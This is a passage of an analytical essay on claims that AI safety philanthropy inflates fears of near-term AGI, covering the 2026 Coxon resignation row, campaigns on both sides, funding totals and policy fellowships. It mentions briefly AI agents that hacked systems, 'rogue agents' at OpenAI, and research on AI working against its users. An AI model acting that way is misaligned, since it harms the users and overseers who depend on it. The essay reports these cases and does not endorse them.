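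In the same week of October 2025, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). Safety groups told Zeff that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics. Kwon's involvement fits poorly with Andreessen's theory, in which a company like OpenAI should welcome the Baptists' efforts.

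In November, Sacks posted about a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg, Sacks claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a global public relations campaign about "Godlike" AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential to speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. The spokesperson added that the organisation supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. In the statement Roytburg quotes, the spokesperson did not dispute the $1 billion total, which came from Weiss-Blatt, or mention when AGI might arrive.

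Sacks's main evidence that the funding had influenced public opinion was the gap between Chinese and American views of AI. But the two countries also differ in media, politics and recent economic growth. A better test would be whether American opinion of AI worsened after the funding began, and whether it worsened more among people who had seen the funded material.

Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about EA, also told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about what the billionaires feared. This was a good reply in 2025, because a $1 billion campaign to spread fear of godlike AI would have mostly failed if the public still had other worries. It is less persuasive now that Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a recent Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate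 risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then, much had happened that could have raised this fear and that no donor had obviously paid for.

### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly backed him, which brought the story much more attention.

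Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience at 100 million people within two days, and by September 25 Johnston counted 173 million views. The number of people was probably smaller, since one person can view a post several times. Johnston also cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI's salience to the public rose more in that week than over the whole previous year.

The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew about a hundredth as many views as the post. The comparison is rough, because scrolling past a post takes less effort than watching a video, but it suggests that a dramatic statement by an insider can reach far more people than a sponsored video.

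By Goertzel's account, the equity that Coxon gave up was two months from vesting, or becoming his to keep.

Axios reported that many people almost immediately took Hubinger's statement for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote that someone had long been preparing this "psy op". He was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who thought Coxon's posts were the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Days later, Musk joined Amodei, Altman and Hassabis in calling for slower AI development.

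Goertzel published his own theory on September 15. He had taken the story at face value until his son looked into Coxon's past. He then came to believe that Coxon was a long-standing "doomer" who had gone to work in the industry and timed his departure with help from a media-savvy EA network.

Besides the reported scholarship from Good Ventures, Goertzel cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two EA funds. He also points to 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation that had for years advised young people to join AI companies and change them from within. Coxon told TIME that he now hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Goertzel takes this as a sign that advocacy was the aim, though he says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

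The administration joined in the same week. On September 14 President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, adds that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the White House reposted. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to strong-arm the military.

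*Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described these posts as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Conservative outlets, including Fox News, took up the theme. Fox's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' claims that Moskovitz's network was fuelling a coordinated campaign.

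Another target was METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither objection is a reason to think METR's measurements are wrong. The foundation also compares the safety field to the "censorship industry" that it believes grew up around social media.

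Later in the month a memo began to circulate inside the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to the movement's interest in animal welfare.

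The memo also described what the adviser called "the Anthropic knot", a set of ties that includes the marriage of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. Amodei and her brother Dario both say they are not effective altruists. The marriage and Karnofsky's former job are facts, and they support the ethics scholars' claim that the companies and the safety donors belong to the same social circle.

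Forlini attributes the administration's hostility partly to fears that regulation would hand China the lead in AI and that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies have lifted. Effective altruists are also a convenient political target, since 70% of those who answered a 2024 survey leaned left. Officials with these fears presumably expect AI to become very important soon. The idea Trump called a hoax, that AI will take over, is a claim about danger.

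### Was it a campaign?

Ough sets out Thayer's evidence that Coxon had organised support. According to Thayer, accounts belonging to "AI doomers" spread the posts in the first minutes, when shares most affect how many people X shows them to, and these people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Thayer named Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn partly finances, and noted that Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic. Finally, the resignation came shortly before what Thayer considered the most radical AI bill ever introduced.

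We'd expect like-minded accounts to share such a post early whether or not anyone planned it. People who worry about AI follow one another, so they see the post first and have the most reason to pass it on.

Shared funders are also hard to avoid in a field with so few large donors. If one donor supports 60% of all safety groups, the chance that five groups picked at random all lack a grant from that donor is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The other 99% of the time, at least one of the five will have a link to the donor, even if the groups have never spoken to each other.

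The timing is a little harder to dismiss, but a resignation at almost any point in the autumn of 2026 would have fallen close to a bill, a company's stock-market listing or the midterm elections. Thayer and Goertzel argue mainly from associations and timing. Drafts that circulated in advance, messages about when to post, or payments would be better evidence of a plan.

Coxon's lost equity is evidence against a profit motive, but it doesn't rule out a planned campaign, whose organisers might have welcomed the credibility it brought. The theory that Anthropic staged the affair to impress investors looks even weaker, because the company would have had to arrange for its own employee to call it reckless just before it offered shares to the public.

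Goertzel's biographical evidence has one legitimate use, which is in assessing Coxon's testimony. News reports presented Coxon as a programmer whom the work itself had frightened. If he already expected disaster in 2021, his alarm in 2026 is weaker evidence of what he saw inside the two companies, and a reader who had treated him as an independent witness should give his testimony less weight. This correction is modest, and it applies whether or not he planned everything alone.

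### The same question about the accusers

Johnston tried to find out whether the backlash against AI safety was itself a campaign. He writes for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. Using AI tools, he searched X by keyword and collected over 10,000 tweets, along with dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

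All nine had been around for a long time and jumped just after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks an essay Amodei published soon afterwards, "We Must Pace the Frontier", helps explain the sudden interest in METR.

Much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. Johnston names Leading the Future and two other advocacy groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, as well as Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast. He also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and from a few on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who regard safety fears as industry hype.

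The method can identify loud accounts, but it can't measure what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. The searches would have missed critics who phrased their objections differently. Sorting tweets by line of attack also takes judgment, and Johnston's employer has a stake in the result. Having someone without a stake re-sort a sample would be a useful check.

The jump after September 8 is also weak evidence of coordination, because thousands of people who had never met were reacting to the same news. Johnston's case, like Thayer's, rests largely on linked funders, similar messages and suggestive timing, so a reader who finds such evidence convincing against one side should find it about as convincing against the other. Johnston comes close to saying this when he writes that the accusation fits the accusers as well as it fits their targets.

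*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 follow-up by Model Republic, identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". The conclusion is partly an inference, because most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship. However, one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group that has links to Brockman and Andreessen and does not reveal its donors.

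ControlAI's sponsorship of YouTube videos means that both sides have paid for promotion.

### Shared suspects, opposite conclusions

The investors and the ethics scholars name many of the same donors, but they agree on little else:

| | Investors and officials | Ethics scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Donors they name | Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin, Bankman-Fried | The same four, plus Musk, Thiel, Altman and Andreessen |
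| View of AI | Powerful and mostly beneficial | Overrated and already harmful |
| View of regulation | As little as possible | Strict rules for AI in use now |
| Who gains from the warnings | Safety groups, Democrats and the largest AI companies | AI companies and the movement behind them |

Andreessen thus makes the accusation in one version and comes under suspicion in the other. In his essay, he is just as dismissive of the ethics scholars' concerns, treating worries about hate speech and algorithmic bias as a pretext for censorship. The scholars, by contrast, consider bias one of the harms that talk of extinction draws attention away from.

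The ethics scholars and the investors agree about who paid for AI safety, which the donors mostly don't deny, but they contradict each other about AI itself. The scholars say the technology is overrated, and if they are right, short timelines are probably wrong. Andreessen says progress will be very fast, in which case the safety groups could have the date about right and be mistaken only about the danger. The investors make the accusation more loudly, but their version therefore lends little support to the claim that forecasts of imminent AGI are exaggerated.

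The camps don't divide neatly by party either. One Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". The left-leaning *New Republic* published Gyauch-Lewis's attack on the movement within three weeks of Curi and Caputo's report on the memo.

Effective altruists have mostly replied by defending the movement as a whole. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to launch the movement, writes that GiveWell has directed $1.4 billion to charities and expects the money to save over 340,000 lives. He adds that members of the movement warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and he thinks recent hacks by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have proved them right. The hacks are evidence about whether people can control AI, but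 Singer doesn't defend anyone's predictions of when AGI will arrive.

In November, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, included more conciliatory replies. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and that its members could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, a charity platform, said it was good that the movement had no leader, even if its story sometimes went untold as a result.

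Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at an effective altruism conference that the movement's turn to AI had once put him off, but that he now thought he had been "totally wrong". His change of mind may not be typical, because people who had stayed sceptical were less likely to attend.

Robinson also said that global health and development had for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. If so, effective altruism could easily survive the news that AGI was fifty years away, because work such as handing out malaria nets doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. An organisation that works only on AI safety would have more to lose from that news.

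## How much money there is and what the totals count

Published totals for AI safety funding range from half a billion dollars to $43 billion, mostly because they count different things. For example, some include money that has been pledged but not spent, and some include spending on other causes, such as malaria nets.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks cited, published the lowest figure at the end of 2023 in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. She added up what effective altruist funders had given since 2014 to reduce existential risk from AI, using the funders' own websites and public collections of grant records, such as OpenBook and Vipul Naik's donation list. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Other contributors were the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals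 and new projects.

She left out work on AI's effects on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. That was the right choice for testing the accusation, because a grant to study biased hiring software gives nobody an incentive to predict imminent AGI.

Totals based on public grant records can be too low because they miss money that donors keep private. They can also be too high, because money that one fund gives to another to pass on may be counted twice. A list of announced grants also doesn't show whether the FTX fund paid everything it had promised before it collapsed.

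The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, used the total to make a different complaint. He estimated that half a billion dollars spent on fighting malaria could have saved 100,000 lives, at $5,000 per life. He was objecting to the donors' priorities, and his objection would still have some force if AGI were five years away but harmless.

### One cryptocurrency gift

The total passed $1 billion when Weiss-Blatt included $665 million that belonged to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a post on X, saved in an online bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she discussed two summaries of the public data, one for $500 million and one for $883 million. Both had omitted the FLI money, and adding it brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

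Nearly all of that $665 million came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creator had sent him a vast number of coins unsolicited. Such gifts are hard to value because selling a large block of a thinly traded coin pushes its price down, so the recipient may end up with much less than the gift's market value on the day it was made.

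Adding the gift to the total also mixes two kinds of figure. The original $500 million is money that funders gave to many recipients, whereas the $665 million is money that one organisation received and could keep for years. The gift makes up 57% of the lower of the two new totals. Sacks was therefore wrong to treat the whole $1 billion as money spent on turning Americans against AI, unless FLI had already spent the gift on that. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt described the money more broadly, saying that donors had put it into efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk.

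In her 2023 article, Weiss-Blatt wrote that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of FLI's funds. For that to be true with Buterin's gift included, Musk would have had to give about $6 billion, so the percentage probably comes from a period or a set of accounts that doesn't include the gift.

### The $2.879 billion total

By October 2026, Weiss-Blatt's total had reached $2.879 billion, from five sources. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives recent annual figures for three of these sources: SFF, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

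| Source of the money | Part of the $2.879 billion | Figures for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $2.034 billion | $351 million committed in 2025; over $1 billion expected for 2026 |
| FLI and its affiliates | $486.2 million | $665 million in Weiss-Blatt's earlier total |
| SFF | $216 million | $35 million in 2025; $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 |
| Macroscopic | $112.4 million | $30 million in 2025; $100 million planned for 2026 |
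| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | $10 million in 2025; about $20 million expected for 2026 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 71% of the total, and grantees have probably not yet spent a large part of its share. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* repeats an older estimate from a LessWrong post that the funder had given $336 million to AI safety by 2024. Adding the $351 million for 2025 makes $687 million, which leaves more than $1.3 billion of its share unaccounted for. Some of the difference may be grants that the older estimate missed, but most of it is probably money committed in 2026, much of it for work that will take years.

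The $336 million estimate is widely repeated. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) uses the same number as evidence of how much money goes to distant risks, but this is probably the same estimate and not an independent one.

The FLI figure is $179 million lower than the one in the earlier total. It covers a network of related organisations, so transfers between them need particular care. If FLI moves $100 million to an affiliate, the network has spent none of it until the affiliate pays somebody outside the network.

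The amount for Schmidt Sciences matches its 2025 grants plus the bulletin's estimate for 2026, so it may include money the foundation had not yet awarded. Schmidt Sciences also does not fit well in a doomer network, because the bulletin describes its wider AI work as more focused on beneficial uses and on making AI more capable.

Weiss-Blatt left a further $868.4 million out of the total. Including that money would have raised it by 30%, to about $3.75 billion. One decision about scope made that much difference, which is a good reason to treat any of these totals as approximate.

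### The $43 billion machine

By far the largest total comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It summarises a 2026 report on effective altruist donors and on Anthropic's founders, investors and staff. By its count, these people have already "deployed" $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion.

About two thirds of the $5.9 billion, or $3.9 billion, is grants from Coefficient Giving for all its causes, so that amount is a poor measure of spending on AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, campaigns for more housing, and better conditions for farm animals among the organisation's achievements. As a total for all causes, $3.9 billion is plausible, and even looks low beside the $7 billion that Smith reports the organisation has given away in its history.

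In the group's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti goes further, rounding the sum up to $6 billion and saying that all of it supported "Democrats and left-wing causes". But the group's own summary puts political giving at just over $611 million, about a tenth of the total. The total also includes non-political spending, such as vaccinating children against malaria.

The group also defines its most quoted percentage, 99.8%, in two different ways, and the New York Post gave a third. The three definitions could easily produce different numbers. In the group's summary, 99.8% is the share of the $611 million that went to Democrats. In its press release, it is the share of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees that went to Democrats. In the Post, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, it is the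 share of candidates receiving money who were Democrats.

The $37.8 billion is a projection based largely on promises by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is in unsold shares. The size of the gifts will depend on the share price, and some could go to causes other than AI.

Pixel Envy, a technology blog, objects that the report mostly covers political spending by people around Anthropic, and calls its page on links to China "pretty weak". The blog also points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which is overseen by a former chief of staff to President Trump. Those ties are a reason to check the group's arithmetic, but they don't make it wrong. A better objection is that the report's total combines campaign donations, vaccine trials and the future value of shares, which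 makes it almost useless to a reader interested in AI forecasts.

### What Coefficient Giving commits each year

Figures from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, are more useful because they cover a defined set of programmes year by year. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

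Even the organisation did not foresee this growth far in advance. In his annual letter that March, Alexander Berger wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to create new organisations that could absorb more money later. An estimate of the year's total based on the letter would have been far too low.

A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users. If the payments are even, the grants come to about $23 million and $35 million a year. A 2026 total that includes both in full will overstate what the two groups can spend that year by about $80 million,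 and the totals for the next two years will understate what they can spend then.

Coefficient Giving's figures for AI may also be incomplete. They are described as covering "technical AI safety, security and field-building", which doesn't mention the AI policy research that the organisation also funds. The bulletin counted $400 million in public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds for 2025, about $50 million more than the organisation's own total.

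The bulletin's figures for the funders it lists add up to roughly $550 million for 2025, nearly three quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. For 2026 they add up to about $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share drops to a little over half. The drop in its share depends on two guesses. The bulletin estimates $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, by doubling the growth in its reported total over six months. It also estimates $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which had so far announced $130 million in such grants. The bulletin notes that some money may be counted twice, and it omits FLI.

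Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropy for reducing climate risk at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million for the whole AI safety field in 2024. Coefficient Giving wanted to attract other donors, so it had a reason to stress how small the field was, but the result is in the same range as the bulletin's count for the following year.

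### Is AI only a minority of the work?

A common reply to the accusation is that AI receives a minority of Coefficient Giving's funding. This was clearly true for most of its history. The older estimate of $336 million for AI was 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given in total. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, so the $351 million for AI was at most about 35%, or 40% if the bulletin's count is more accurate.

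The comparison is closer for 2026. Coefficient Giving began the year with a commitment of $175 million to charities that GiveWell recommends, and in July it raised this to $1 billion, as it announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). By the time it published its update on AI, it had also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the total that Smith reports. He writes that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes the GiveWell allocation as roughly half of this. But AI, GiveWell and biosecurity together come to at least $2.15 billion, before counting farm animals, housing or scientific research. The $2 billion most likely measures something closer to payments, though rounding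 or the timing of the interview could also explain part of the gap.

A rough calculation using commitments gives an idea of AI's share. In 2025 everything other than AI and biosecurity received about $600 million. Suppose that this stayed the same in 2026, apart from the extra $825 million for GiveWell:

- With the extra GiveWell money, the total is $1,000 million + $150 million + $600 million + $825 million = $2,575 million, and AI's share is 39%.
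- Without it, the total is $1,750 million, and AI's share is 57%.

The reply therefore probably still holds for 2026, but only because of the GiveWell increase, which Coefficient Giving calls a "one-off surge". If AI giving stays at $1 billion a year and the surge ends, other programmes would have to grow considerably to keep AI in the minority. They may well do so, since *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says that Coefficient Giving is expanding its whole global health portfolio and looking for new areas that could absorb much more money.

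Counting payments instead of announcements could give a different result. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell had committed just over $400 million by mid-year and expected its grants for all of 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion. That forecast covers money from every donor, so some of Coefficient Giving's billion may not reach charities until 2027. Much of the AI money will also arrive late, and these announcements don't provide enough information to calculate the share of actual payments.

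Even if all of the $2.034 billion in Weiss-Blatt's total counts as AI safety funding, it is 29% of the $7 billion that Smith reports for the organisation's whole history.

But the reply is about the funder, while the accusation is mostly about the organisations it funds. Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2023 that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That nonprofit depended on Open Philanthropy just as much whether AI was 12% or 57% of the funder's budget.

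### What the money pays for

Nobody publishes a figure for how much of this money pays people to predict when AGI will arrive or to warn the public about AGI. The available records give only rough limits on that amount.

Technical research is the easiest part to identify. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants. Technical research rose from 27% to 45% of the organisation's AI funding, while everything else grew from $122 million to $194 million. Technical research took about 60% of the total increase, which is evidence against the theory that the money mainly buys publicity.

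The largest grants of 2026 are also technical. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). That grant and the Redwood grant total at least $230 million. A further $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, which is closer to recruitment than to technical work. The funder chose to publicise these grants, so they may not be typical.

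Epoch AI is the named grantee whose work is closest to forecasting. Its $68 million is less than 7% of the $1 billion expected for the year, and that money also pays for benchmarks, data and research on the economics of AI. Other grantees make forecasts too, so the share for forecasting could be higher, but these records contain no evidence that it approaches the share for technical research.

Persuasion is much harder to measure because it overlaps with training and policy research. A course on AI risk may produce useful researchers and also convince them that AGI is near. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about ten years on persuading influential institutions that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that they recently changed strategy and began paying for videos aimed at the general public. Counting all of Coefficient Giving's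 non-technical AI money as persuasion would put the share at 55% of its AI funding in 2025, but this is far too high an estimate for public warnings alone because it includes security work and scholarships.

Warnings can also have a large effect for very little money. The open letters from FLI and the Center for AI Safety received extensive news coverage in 2023, and a letter costs much less to produce than a laboratory's computing power. Persuasion could therefore account for most of the influence of AI safety funding even if it is a small part of the budget.

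### Why a large total is not evidence of an incentive effect

Weiss-Blatt more than doubled her first total by adding FLI's $665 million, but she learned nothing new from the correction about whether any grantee had moved an AGI forecast earlier to get a grant. The same $2.879 billion could have gone to people who already expected AGI soon, to people who changed their predictions to please a donor, or to engineers who never make predictions.

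Timing also limits the latest total's use as evidence, because much of the money was committed in 2026. A grant approved in August 2026 did not pay for a forecast published in 2023. The hope of such a grant could have influenced the forecast, but showing this would require evidence of what the forecaster expected to receive at the time.

Coefficient Giving's comparison puts climate change funding at about 20 times AI safety funding, so someone who treats a large budget as a sign of exaggeration should be much more suspicious of warnings about climate change than of warnings about AI. Most people would want to check the climate warnings against temperature records instead.

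Each organisation's share of income from funders who care about short timelines would be more useful than the totals. Suppose a university receives $20 million of its $1 billion budget from a safety funder, and a small nonprofit receives $1.9 million of its $2 million. The university adds about ten times as much to the published total, but the nonprofit would have to close if the funder left. If money distorts forecasts, we'd expect to see it first at the nonprofit. Coefficient Giving says that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to help them do this. A grantee that succeeds has more freedom to publish a forecast its largest donor dislikes, even if the extra donors increase the field's total.

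## Grants for journalists and congressional fellows

If safety donors' money helps spread claims that AGI is near, the effect should show up in Congress and the press, where a few well-placed people can reach many others. Donors have paid people in both. The payments and placements are mostly on record, but it is much harder to find out whether they changed what anyone said, or whether the people funded were discussing when AGI would arrive.

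### Horizon's fellows in Washington

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022, when it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in government.

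Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI companies to have a licence, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A programme can attract mostly people who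 share its founders' interests even if it doesn't test anyone's beliefs.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on issues in which their funder had a stake. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Moskovitz. Levine replied that such rules would burden the richest companies most and so help smaller ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would take only "one shot" at AI and use it on the wrong risks.

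None of this shows that a fellow changed a bill. Heinrich's office said the senator decided his own policy, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. A fair test would compare the bills and hearings of offices that received a fellow with those of offices that requested one but didn't get one.

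The complaints were also about danger and regulation, not about when AGI would arrive. The critics objected that the network cared too much about *long-term* threats, which is nearly the opposite of objecting that it exaggerates how soon AGI will arrive. Someone may call extinction a long-term risk and still expect it within ten years, so the two complaints can overlap, but the article doesn't give any fellow's forecast.

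In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It found two whose work had involved export controls on technology such as advanced chips. Many effective altruists support these controls, but so do national security hawks, so a fellow could have worked on them in an office that already favoured them. A source close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

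Horizon is still growing. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's claim to have helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years. Horizon was recruiting its 2027 fellows by the summer of 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Horizon's current funders are only partly public. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors whose names aren't in the filings. The couple's real share could therefore be well above 39%. Horizon says its many donors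 span the ideological spectrum. Filings for 2025 and 2026 may not appear for some time.

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also place technical experts in Congress. Venkatasubramanian thought Open Philanthropy was following the same approach as Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive, who had built his own network of advisers in Washington. These programmes exist partly because congressional offices have few technical staff of their own.

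### The researcher who feared losing funding

At the end of 2023 a second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington who asked for anonymity "to avoid losing funding". The researcher said that people in Washington had come to take existential risk from AI for granted, often with little evidence, because the message was repeated so often. The researcher was describing amplification, and the request for anonymity may also be a sign of an incentive effect.

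The statement is some evidence for the incentive effect, but it is weak. One person believed open criticism could cost them money. Such a belief can keep people quiet even if the funder would never punish anyone, and their silence makes a field look more united than it is. But the researcher didn't describe anyone losing a grant, or claim to have changed a forecast or to know anyone who had. The criticism was about the evidence for existential risk, so drawing conclusions about predicted AGI dates would require a further inference.

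The article gives similar reasons for withholding the names of other biosecurity researchers, though some of its anonymous mentions may refer to the same person. It drew on more than half a dozen sceptics. The reporter presumably sought them out, so we can't tell how common the fear was among all grantees. A survey that asked grantees when they expect AGI, and let a random half answer anonymously, would show whether this fear affects the dates they give.

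Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, made a more direct claim, under her own name, that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic biological risks, explicitly to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. If Connell is right, money changed what people studied and how they described it, which is close to what critics of AI forecasts allege. But her example is about pandemics, and a centre can change its topics without misstating how likely a risk is.

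The anonymous researcher also said that scary hyperbole could impress a policymaker in the first two meetings, but that the subject then faded unless somebody proposed something to do about it.

### The Tarbell Center and its host newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, pays reporters to cover AI at established news organisations. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in donations up to the autumn of 2026, with 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. Because one donor provides so much of its income, Tarbell is a good place to check whether AI safety funding distorts news coverage.

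According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows take a three-month course and then work in a newsroom for nine months, on salaries of $75,000 to $135,000. Tarbell interviews applicants, then the newsrooms do, so both have a say in who gets a place. Hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times. Fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, and Tarbell says it never directs coverage, assignments or angles.

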